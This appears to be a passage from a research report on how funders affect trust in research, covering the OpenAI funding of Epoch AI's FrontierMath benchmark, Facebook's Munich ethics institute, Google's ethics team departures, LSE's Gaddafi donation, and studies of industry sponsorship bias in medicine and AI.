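Few groups rely on companies alone. The safety nonprofit FAR.AI received funding commitments of over $30 million in 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists the AI Safety Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, as well as the three philanthropic funders already mentioned. FAR.AI argues that this range of funders helps it stay independent and survive changes in what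 funders want.

Little of FAR.AI's funding comes from companies. The AI Safety Fund's second-round calls capped grants at $600,000 or less, so its grant to FAR.AI was probably no more than 2% of FAR.AI's total funding. Losing the grant would have little effect on FAR.AI, but a critic might still mention it, so a small amount of company money can carry a reputational risk out of proportion to its value.

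There are also financial links among the five funders. Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both helped pay for the AI Safety Fund. Coefficient Giving provided the money to found CSET and, according to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*, the $12 million that FAR.AI passes on to other researchers. FAR.AI's announcement doesn't break down the $30 million by funder, so outsiders can't tell whether FAR.AI could manage without its largest funder.

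## Cases in which a funder damaged trust

In the four cases in this section, people lost trust because a research group hid who was paying it, a company with a poor reputation paid for research on ethics, another company pushed out two of its own ethics researchers, and a university took money from a dictator's family. None of the cases includes proof that a funder changed a research finding. The FrontierMath case matters most for AI safety, because the recipient was testing the funder's product.

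### How OpenAI's role in FrontierMath stayed secret

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, built FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for it. A test like this is of little use if a model has already seen the answers, so Epoch kept nearly all the problems private. When Epoch introduced the test in November 2024, no model could solve more than about 2% of the problems.

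On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved 25.2% of the benchmark's problems. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Until then, the public could not have known that OpenAI was involved. In the new line, Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for and owned the problems, or that it had most of the solutions.

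The contract partly caused the delay. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, and asked for it before the November launch. OpenAI agreed only shortly before it announced o3. The contract did allow Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work, but many of them never heard this.

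In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong that contributors to its math benchmark had not been told about OpenAI's funding. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reports that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch should have "pushed harder for the ability to be transparent", especially with the mathematicians.

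In apologizing for poor communication, Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch could check OpenAI's results with a hold-out set of problems OpenAI had not seen. The statement about the hold-out set gave readers a misleading impression. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing the set and could not vouch for o3's score until it had used the set.

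Epoch published a fuller account a few days later. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and had the questions and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch was still finalising. OpenAI would get only the questions for those 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore run the benchmark at any time, but its competitors had to wait for Epoch to test their models.

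### Was the o3 score tainted?

Epoch has admitted to the secrecy and to its failure to inform contributors. The failure to inform them may be more serious, because it denied them an informed choice. A mathematician who worries about the pace of AI progress might write problems for an independent test but refuse to write them for OpenAI. Another might have taken part anyway but asked for more money. Nobody has published a survey of the contributors, so it is unclear how many would have declined.

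Critics also suspected that OpenAI had used its access to raise o3's score. A company could do this by training a model on the solutions, or on new problems that closely resemble the old ones. Without training on the problems, it could also use them to choose between versions of a model, which would favour versions that happened to do well on this particular test. A promise not to train on the problems doesn't clearly rule out this last method, and outsiders can't easily check whether a company has kept such a promise.

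Meyer reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and demanded that OpenAI explain how it had used the material. An OpenAI researcher replied publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development. Glazer thought OpenAI's score was genuine.

The economist Paul Romer thought Glazer was naive. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he argues that a company racing to dominate a market can gain from a lie even if the truth comes out later, because by then its customers may have nowhere else to go. He also thought the hold-out set was a sham, because if OpenAI had the 50 questions, it could pay mathematicians to solve them. He predicted that Epoch would never get to test o3 independently.

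That prediction was wrong. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Epoch found that it solved about 10% of the problems, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025). This was well below the 25% that OpenAI had announced, but Epoch had tested a different version of the model under different conditions, so the result did not settle the argument.

OpenAI had been fairly open about one of those conditions. When it announced o3, its research chief, Mark Chen, said the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a lot of computing power on each problem, as quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Wenda Zhou, also of OpenAI, later said the company had tuned the released version to be cheaper and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*.

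Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that OpenAI may also have used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. If the 180 were among the 290, this can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is about 29 correct answers, and even if all 29 were among the 180, the released model would have solved only 16% of them. In that case, the rest must come from the model, the computing power or the way OpenAI ran the test.

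Cheating does not explain the gap especially well. OpenAI also had the solutions to most of the problems in Epoch's test, so a model that had memorised them should have done well there, unless OpenAI had removed that knowledge from the released version. But Epoch tested only the released version, so it could not confirm the 25%.

Results from later models are more informative, because Epoch has compared their scores on problems that OpenAI can see and problems that it can't. The original problems make up Tiers 1–3 of the benchmark, and Tier 4 is a harder set that OpenAI commissioned later. The table uses figures from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, which covers an OpenAI model from 2026. It leaves out the few problems Epoch has made public.

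| Problems | Does OpenAI have the questions? | Does OpenAI have the solutions? | Score of GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3: 237 problems | Yes | Yes | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3: 53 held-out problems | Yes | No | 42% |
| Tier 4: 28 problems | Yes | Yes | 25% |
| Tier 4: 20 held-out problems | No | No | 55% |

In Tiers 1–3 the model did somewhat better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, as one would expect if that access had helped, but in Tier 4 it did much worse on them. Epoch reports that neither difference is statistically significant.

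Tier 4 answers Romer better, because OpenAI doesn't have even the questions for the 20 held-out problems and so couldn't have paid anyone to solve them. Two earlier OpenAI models did better on the held-out problems than on the others. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 50% of the held-out problems and 18% of the others, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five of them from the held-out set.

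However, all three models took the same test, so their results are not independent evidence. The 20 held-out problems may just be easier. Epoch could check this by publishing the same comparison for models from Google or Anthropic, which have seen neither group of problems. If those models also do better on the held-out problems, we can infer little about OpenAI from the pattern.

Access to the solutions seems unlikely to have given OpenAI's recent models a large advantage. The 25% score for o3 remains unconfirmed. Epoch could have avoided much of the suspicion by finishing a hold-out set before OpenAI announced a score.

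The benchmark also contained errors that the argument about funding did not reveal. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. These ordinary mistakes may have distorted the published scores more than OpenAI's access did.

### What Epoch AI changed

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they started work, and to disclose both publicly. It has since done so in at least some cases. When xAI paid for a test of its Grok 4 model in 2025, Epoch said so on the results page and added that it had signed no confidentiality agreement and would publish the results however the model performed.

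Epoch also changed who owns its work. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes Epoch as the sole owner of a newer benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems, launched in July 2026. Any company can buy access, on the same terms, to the programs that check the answers. The only buyer at launch was OpenAI, so Epoch was still earning money from OpenAI.

Epoch doesn't seem to have lost its main donor over the affair. Coefficient Giving gave it $8.5 million in April 2025, three months after the apology, and another $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Each was larger than any grant it had made to Epoch before the affair. There is no similar measure of whether the mathematicians and the wider public trust Epoch again. They have less information than a donor, who can ask Epoch's managers what went wrong and decide whether to believe them.

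### Facebook's ethics institute in Munich

The Technical University of Munich (TUM) was open about its funder from the start. In January 2019 Facebook announced that it would give $7.5 million over five years to set up an institute for AI ethics at the university. The timing was awkward for both, because Facebook was being criticized for the spread of hateful content on its platform and for the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had misused Facebook users' data.

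Some critics thought Facebook was buying respectability. *Warum Facebook ein Institut für Ethik in München finanziert*, an article on the German digital rights site Netzpolitik, called the grant successful marketing. Williams (2019) warned in the New Statesman article *Will a £6m Facebook grant compromise the independence* that experts who take technology companies' money risk being gagged.

Others worried about "ethics washing", in which a company pays for ethical advice in the hope of avoiding regulation. Virginia Dignum of Delft University of Technology raised this danger in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019), but said she didn't know enough about the Munich institute to judge it. Raja Chatila, a robotics researcher in Paris, welcomed company money for research on ethics but didn't think it should absolve the companies of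 responsibility.

The institute's director, Christoph Lütge, defended the grant, telling Times Higher Education that the university had written confirmation that the institute could spend the money on any research it liked. He said no Facebook employee would sit on the advisory board. He also said the money would pay for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers on temporary contracts, so the institute would be under less pressure to win a second grant and have less reason to avoid annoying Facebook. He saw nothing wrong with Facebook improving its reputation if the research made algorithms fairer or safer.

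These safeguards were reasonable, though the argument about temporary contracts is weaker than it looks. The university wouldn't have permanent salaries to pay when the grant ended, but the institute would need new money to continue, and Facebook would be an obvious place to ask. Lütge was also looking for other backers, which would do more to solve this problem.

Facebook's announcement gave critics another reason for concern because it said the company looked forward to offering "an industry perspective on academic research proposals" (Quiñonero Candela, 2019, *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*). Researchers could ignore the advice, but a company that comments on proposals can influence which questions they study, even if it never asks to see a result.

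In July 2019 Verena Osgyan, a Green member of Bavaria's parliament, asked the state government for the text of the contract. The science ministry's reply appears in the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019* (2019). The ministry wrote that it didn't have the text, but that the university had told it Facebook could have no influence of any kind. It also pointed to the university's codes of conduct on fundraising and research, and saw no reason for concern.

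The ministry had therefore vouched for a contract it had not read. The university's statements may have been accurate, but repeating them could not reassure anyone who already doubted the university. Publishing the contract would have been more convincing. The institute went ahead. The critics quoted here had warned of what might happen, but they did not report any interference by Facebook.

### Researchers who refused Google's money

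Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left the company in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell.

Some outside researchers responded by refusing Google's money. Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at Western University in Canada, turned down a $60,000 research award. In May 2021 three groups that support under-represented researchers, Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP, stopped accepting sponsorship from Google.

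They objected to Google's treatment of its staff and did not want to help its reputation by taking its money. They did not accuse Google of interfering with their own work. Their concern differed from the usual one, which is that a funder will damage the recipient's reputation.

The refusals made the objection credible because the researchers gave up funding. Google lost little, and it didn't reinstate either Gebru or Mitchell. A professor with a university salary can refuse an award more easily than a small nonprofit that needs the money for payroll, so those who accept company money in such circumstances may have fewer alternatives rather than lower standards.

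### The London School of Economics and the Gaddafi foundation

The London School of Economics (LSE) had more formal checks than any other recipient in this section, but they failed. In 2009 it accepted a £1.5 million gift for its Centre for Global Governance from a foundation led by Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, the son of Libya's ruler. Saif had recently completed a PhD at LSE.

The Woolf Inquiry's *An inquiry into the LSE's links with Libya* (2011) describes how the university reached its decision. David Held, a professor who co-directed the centre, travelled to Libya in December 2008, when Saif was asked for a donation. In March 2009, the committee that looked at donations referred the gift to LSE's governing council, subject to several questions. The fundraising office had prepared a note on the foundation, but the committee never saw it.

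One question was where the money came from. In May, Held passed on Saif's assurance that it would come from companies, not the Libyan state, and named BP, Shell and British Gas. This turned out to be wrong. The council accepted the gift on 23 June, and Held joined the foundation's board five days later.

Fred Halliday, a professor of international relations who had retired from LSE the year before, objected by email on 8 July. The university signed the gift agreement nine days later, the day Saif graduated.

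In August, Scotland released the Libyan man convicted of the Lockerbie bombing, and LSE decided to put the gift to its council again. In September, Saif's assistant supplied a new list of three sponsors, all companies working in Libya or bidding for work there. The fundraising office wrote a note on them, which the council never saw. Halliday objected again, this time in person, but in October the council confirmed its decision to accept the gift.

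The new list mattered because companies seeking government contracts had an obvious reason to pay a foundation led by the ruler's son. Times Higher Education's *LSE's 'mistakes were legion' in Libyan dealings, Woolf finds* reports that some people at the university feared the gift was recycled bribe money but did not fully convey this to the council. Held, who had also been Saif's informal academic adviser, argued for the gift at the October meeting. The council therefore heard most from someone with close ties to the donor, and did not see the independent research that its own staff had done.

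LSE's director, Howard Davies, resigned over the school's links to Libya on 3 March 2011, during the uprising against the Gaddafi regime. Times Higher Education's *LSE director resigns* reports that the council accepted his resignation "with great regret and reluctance" and asked Lord Woolf, a former head of the English judiciary, to investigate. According to The Independent, LSE had by then received £300,000, the first of five planned payments, and it never received the rest. Its commercial arm had also won a £2.2 million contract to train Libyan civil servants.

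The BBC's *LSE criticised for links with Gaddafi regime in Libya* reports that Woolf described a "chapter of failures" and concluded that mistakes and errors of judgement had damaged LSE's reputation. Judith Rees, who had replaced Davies, wrote in *Gaddafi affair shows we must be clear and robust about ethics* (2011) that LSE accepted all of Woolf's recommendations.

There was little sign that the money had affected anyone's research. LSE said it came without academic restrictions and paid for work on human rights, democracy and civil society, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain's LSE slammed over Gaddafi ties*. But Woolf found that the timing of the payment had led people to believe that Saif had bought his degree. A contract guaranteeing academic freedom protects a university's findings, but it can't dispel that kind of suspicion.

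### Comparing the four cases

| Case | What was secret | Funder's stake in the work | Recipient's checks | Speed of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | OpenAI's role, for six weeks; its ownership and access, for longer | High: the benchmark tested its own models | Epoch asked for permission to disclose, but launched without it | Apology and fuller account within days of the complaint |
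| Munich | The contract, at least from the ministry | Moderate: research could affect regulation and Facebook's image | Written guarantee, codes of conduct, advisory board | No interference to correct |
| Google | Nothing about the offers | Varied: some money was for research, some for community groups | The recipients judged Google by its conduct | Researchers refused within months |
| LSE | The true source of the money | Low in the research, high in the donor's image | A committee, two staff notes and two council votes | 20 months after Halliday's first objection |

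The funder's stake in the work doesn't predict how much damage a recipient will suffer. OpenAI had the most to gain from a particular result, but Epoch kept both its largest donor and OpenAI's business. The Gaddafi foundation's gift helped to end the director's career, even though the foundation had little interest in what the centre's researchers found. A recipient who asks only whether a funder might bias the findings would have missed most of the danger at LSE, although that question would have revealed the danger at Epoch.

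Disclosing the funder helped, but it didn't prevent criticism. TUM named Facebook on the first day and still faced objections, though nobody could accuse it of hiding its funder. If Epoch had named OpenAI at the launch, some people would still have objected to the contract, but the mathematicians could have known who the funder was when they decided whether to take part. Experiments can measure the effect of disclosure on trust more reliably than a few cases can.

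Who saw the results also mattered more than the number of checks. LSE's staff did the right research twice, but it never reached the people who had to decide. A small nonprofit with no committees could do better by giving its board a one-page note on each large funder, written by someone who had not asked for the money.

Epoch's quick response may have limited the damage, but it also had an easier task than LSE because it could publish the facts and change its next contract. LSE could not undo its association with the Gaddafi family, and the uprising made a 2009 decision look much worse than it had at the time. A funder's later conduct can therefore hurt a recipient even if the recipient discloses everything and the research is sound.

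The press is more likely to report failures, so these cases can't show how often company or government money damages trust. Epoch lists 13 organisations as clients or collaborators, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and two British government bodies, but only its contract with OpenAI became a scandal. Press reports can also make the risk look too small, because a funder who quietly persuades a researcher to drop an awkward question may leave nothing for a journalist to find.

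## Statistical studies of sponsors and research results

When a manufacturer sponsors a study of its own drug or medical device, the result is about 27% more likely to favour the product than when somebody else pays. Researchers have counted how many AI academics take company money and examined the topics of company-linked papers, but no study seems to have compared the findings of AI safety evaluations by who funded them.

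### Drug trials

The 27% comes from Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues. Cochrane is an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The team found 75 papers that compared manufacturers' studies with other people's. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

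Lundh and colleagues expressed the difference as a risk ratio, which is the share of sponsored studies with a given outcome divided by the share of other studies with that outcome. A ratio of 1 means no difference. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* reported that 85% of company-funded trials had a positive main result, compared with 67% of the others. Dividing 85 by 67 gives a risk ratio of 1.27, which happens to match Cochrane's average.

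| Outcome | Risk ratio, company-sponsored to other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
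| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

The confidence interval is roughly the range of values that fit the data. For harms, it runs from well below 1 to nearly 3, so these papers don't show whether sponsorship affects results on harms. The evidence on effectiveness is the strongest, though Cochrane rates it only "moderate".

Company-sponsored studies were about as good as others at assigning patients at random, keeping track of them and reporting the planned outcomes. They were better at blinding, which means hiding from patients and doctors who is getting which treatment. These are the usual measures of trial quality, so sloppier work by companies doesn't seem to explain their different results.

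A company can run a trial that passes these checks and still tilt the result by comparing its drug with a weak alternative. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most company-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. The choice of comparison may also explain part of the gap in the biologic trials. Among trials against another active treatment, 85% of company-funded ones and 71% of the others were positive. Against a placebo or no treatment, the figures were 89% and 80%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but these smaller groups of trials might have been too small to detect a real one.

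Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) quotes Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, calling it "definitive evidence" that company funding biases results. That goes a little too far, since companies may simply sponsor trials of drugs that are likely to do well.

In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), the economist Tamar Oostrom got round this problem by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different sponsors. If one drug is better, it should do better regardless of who funds the trial. ScienceBlog gives the example of the antidepressants Effexor and Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that its maker, Wyeth, funded alone, but in only one of the three with other funding.

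Three trials are a small sample, but Oostrom found the same pattern across her wider dataset. Differences in dose, trial length and the patients' age or severity of illness explained little of it. Publication bias, the tendency for disappointing trials to stay unpublished, explained more. She suggests that pre-registration, which means listing a trial on a public register before it starts, may help because people can then see when results are missing.

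This finding carries over to AI safety better than the others from medicine. If unpublished trials account for much of sponsorship's effect on results, a company that has a say in which studies are published can skew the evidence without corrupting any individual study. Thinking Machines' grant terms give the company a say in what is published.

Not every comparison finds a sponsorship effect. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no link between company funding and the size of the benefit in cardiovascular trials. But companies had funded 88% of those trials, so there were few other trials to compare them with.

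### Which questions get asked

A sponsor can also influence research before it starts by choosing which questions to fund. In 2018 Alice Fabbri and colleagues, including Bero, published a scoping review of 36 studies on how companies affect research agendas. According to the University of Sydney (2018), 19 of these showed that companies tend to favour questions about things they can sell.

Of the other 17 studies, seven drew on internal company documents, which revealed deliberate attempts to steer whole fields towards topics that supported a company's legal or political position. Ten used surveys and interviews, in which researchers were generally aware that sponsors might affect their priorities. The internal documents are the best evidence of intent, but they usually become public only through lawsuits or leaks, so the companies they describe may be worse than most.

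In another study by Fabbri and colleagues, 40% of the projects that food companies sponsored dealt with lack of exercise, and 10% with highly processed food. Lack of exercise does harm people's health, and all of these projects may have been sound. But someone who read only this research would find four times as many projects on exercise as on the sponsors' products.

It is less certain whether company money has changed what academics in general study. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* describes earlier work on this as divided and notes that much of it relied on asking researchers, who may not notice outside influences on their choices.

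### Company money in computer science departments

Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) is the best-known count for AI. It used CVs and personal websites to check whether 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Of the 149 professors with enough information to tell, 77 (52%) had received company money. There was too little information on the other 118, so the true share could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. Abdalla and Abdalla then widened the definition to include company-funded doctoral or postdoctoral work and any past employment, including internships. Under that definition, 84% of those with enough information had a tie to one of the companies.

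They were most concerned about professors who had published on AI ethics. Of the 33 whose funding they could trace, 19 (58%) had received company money, and 32 had some kind of tie to a company. In the same tables, 48 of 83 professors working on AI of any kind had received company money, which is also 58%. Companies therefore seem to have funded AI researchers in general, rather than singling out ethicists as potential critics.

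The count includes small awards from long ago and covers only four elite universities. Abdalla and Abdalla also didn't compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote, so their figures show that companies had an opportunity for influence, but not that they used it.

To argue that companies use funding to influence research, Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with the tobacco industry, which spent decades funding research that drew attention away from smoking. They acknowledge that the comparison is weakened by most people's belief that technology companies have done more good than harm, and that it is much harder to show that an algorithm has damaged democracy than that smoking has killed someone. Lawsuits also produced an archive of documents that exposed the tobacco companies' motives, and no similar archive exists for technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla also admit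 that they chose tobacco partly because readers already dislike it. The comparison suggests what to look for, but it isn't evidence that technology companies have done the same things.

### What company-linked AI papers look like

Newer studies examine papers instead of people. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI behind chatbots. Just under 28% had at least one author from a company, and in 2024 the share was more than a third. About a tenth of these papers came entirely from companies, so most were collaborations with academics. Bosten and Kleinberg count any company affiliation as a conflict of interest, whether or not it affected the work. They were surprised that the field's main professional body, the Association for Computational Linguistics, didn't require authors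 to declare such conflicts.

A paper's funders can differ from its authors' affiliations. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) traced funding through the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. It also separated public and nonprofit funding from no funding, which few studies do.

| Papers from 2018 to 2022 | Company funding | Public or nonprofit funding | No declared funding |
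|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all papers | 10% | 51% | 39% |
| Median citations | 86 | 44 | 10 |
| Average age of the work they cite | 4.79 years | 4.92 years | 5.03 years |
| Share of their citations that go to ten main fields | 77% | 75% | 72% |

Company-funded papers are cited far more often. This may be because companies pick better researchers, or give them computing power and data that others can't afford. Some of the most-cited papers describe free tools such as Meta's PyTorch, which other researchers cite because they use it. Citation counts don't show whether a paper's findings are correct or favor its sponsor.

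Some of the study's other claims are weaker. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% of those with public or nonprofit money. But they counted a company-funded paper as high-impact at 570 citations and a publicly funded one at 893. They also describe company-funded research as increasingly insular because it favours other company-funded work, but by their own measure, papers with public funding, or none, favoured their own kind even more. The difference in the age of cited work is about three months.

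Company papers aren't necessarily less open about their methods either. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. Academic papers used to give more of the details needed to repeat an experiment, but company-affiliated papers now do better on most of the items checked. One possible reason is that companies now publish fewer papers at these conferences, and the ones they still publish resemble ordinary academic work. If so, the research companies withhold matters more than the quality of what they publish.

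The most relevant comparison for AI safety is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). It sorts 1,178 papers on safety and reliability by whether their authors worked at one of five AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, or at one of six American universities. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while the universities did more work on ethics and bias.

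Strauss and colleagues argue that companies "severely neglect" the risks of AI products already in use, such as misinformation and bad medical advice. Keyword searches found these and similar topics in 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI and only 6% of the universities' papers, so both groups neglected them. The relative gap was wider for some topics, such as misinformation, which came up in about 1.5% of university papers and 0.5% of company papers. But companies wrote about hallucinations and other errors more often than universities did, in 1.6% of their papers compared with 0.8%. Customers complain about errors, which would give companies a commercial reason to study them.

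Counting papers can't settle whether this pattern is a distortion, because that depends on which risks matter most. Strauss and colleagues think commercial motives and a preoccupation with human extinction have drawn companies towards alignment. Many AI safety researchers would say that alignment is the right priority and that universities do too little of it.

### Ties that nobody declares

All these counts depend on researchers disclosing who pays them. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such disclosure is in a neighbouring field. They took 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and searched public records for the authors' recent links to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They found links for 49% of the papers, but the paper itself revealed one in only 20% of cases. Of the papers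 that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a link.

Their definition of a link is broad, so writing a paper with a Microsoft employee counts even if the new work is about Twitter. But many links are also missing from public records. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of journal editors and found that public sources recorded only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. If AI researchers are similar, the 10% of papers that Gnewuch and Ruas classed as company-funded could be a serious underestimate.

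Researchers with company links wrote more than their share of the papers on why people pass on false news, and less than their share of those on how social media platforms work. The first topic puts more of the blame on users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't know why. Companies may have changed what researchers study, or may have supported people who were already interested in users' behaviour. If they did the latter, a grant recipient who never changes a word to please a sponsor could still be part of a skewed field.

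Small technical choices can also favour a sponsor without any dishonesty. An earlier paper by Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), compares two sets of studies involving Meta. In one, on the benefits of its platform to wellbeing, Meta's researchers accepted a result as significant if there was less than a 10% probability of seeing one that strong by chance. In the other, a collaboration with academics on the 2020 American election, the team used a stricter test, which corrected for the number of questions asked. The team classed a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who stopped using the platform as not significant, though it would have been significant under the looser rule. Correcting for many questions is good practice, so the fault, if any, lies in applying different standards to benefits and harms.

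### AI test results by funder

The closest study to a comparison of AI evaluations by funder measures how much detail they contain. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored reports on bias, privacy, environmental costs and four other subjects from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the test). Developers' reports on their own models averaged 0.77, and outsiders' reports averaged 2.64.

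Part of this gap comes from how the team found the reports. They searched for outside studies of each subject, so the outside studies they found had something to report. Developers' release reports were included regardless and scored zero on anything they left out. The scores also measure only how much an evaluator discloses, not whether the result is favourable or correct. The team excluded joint evaluations with METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute because these dealt with other subjects, such as biosecurity. Interviews with developers revealed more about motives. One employee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

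A few comparisons of AI test results by funder exist in medicine. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* pools studies of software that looks for broken bones in X-rays. The software found 94% of fractures in company-funded studies, compared with 89% in the others, but it also raised false alarms in 14% of people without a fracture, compared with 10%. Only four company-funded studies reported these figures, and the confidence intervals overlap, so there is no clear sign of bias in either direction.

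In other areas, there is little independent work to compare. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that only 38% of 131 studies of eye-imaging software were independent of the manufacturer. *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* puts the figure for stroke software at 86%, but notes that the most favourable claims about the software's newest uses often come from manufacturers.

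Researchers could adapt Oostrom's method to AI safety by comparing the results that evaluators with different funders got from the same test on the same version of a model. There are probably too few comparable results so far. Even OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3 on FrontierMath came from different versions of the model. Evaluators would also have to register their tests in advance, or the comparison would miss the unpublished ones.

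### Governments and foundations

Most of these studies test only whether companies bias results. Medical studies usually group governments, charities and universities together as the comparison for companies. If a government agency also biased results towards the answers it wanted, a risk ratio would show only the difference between its bias and the companies'. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning clinical trials, warns that trials without company money can also be biased.

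*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* compares reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect people's weight, grouped by who sponsored them. Three of the four reviews that sweetener companies sponsored had results that favoured the drinks, compared with one of the ten that governments or nonprofits sponsored. With so few reviews, the size of this difference is very uncertain. Six of the ten government or nonprofit reviews had a high risk of bias because of their methods, so public or nonprofit funding didn't guarantee careful work.

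In AI, Reuel and colleagues give average scores for the detail in developers' release reports. Universities averaged 0.77, companies and nonprofits 0.56, and governments 0.36. These scores don't cover government grants to outside researchers, but they are a reason not to assume that a public body will be more open than a company.

There is even less evidence on philanthropists. Strauss and colleagues, who criticise AI companies' research priorities, had funding from three foundations, including the McGovern foundation, which also contributed to the AI Safety Fund. Nothing suggests that this affected their conclusions, but a critic who distrusts company-funded research could raise the same objection to their work. It would be more important to test whether Coefficient Giving's grantees reach different conclusions about AI risk from other researchers, but no study seems to have done this, and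 it would be hard to do well. Coefficient Giving picks people who already share many of its concerns, and it funds so much of the field that, as in cardiology, there may be few researchers without its funding to compare them with.

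## Experiments on paid auditors, disclosure and trust

In an experiment with factories in India, pollution auditors became much more honest when the factories could no longer choose or pay them. But the experiment changed several things at once, and AI evaluation lacks some of the conditions that helped it succeed. Disclosing a conflict of interest is easier than removing it, but in some experiments disclosure made readers distrust rigorous research or led advisers to give worse advice.

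### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the state of Gujarat, factories that could cause serious pollution must have an environmental audit every year. Normally the factory chooses and pays a certified audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and report to the factory and the state regulator.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative. Before they began, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told them that the existing reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

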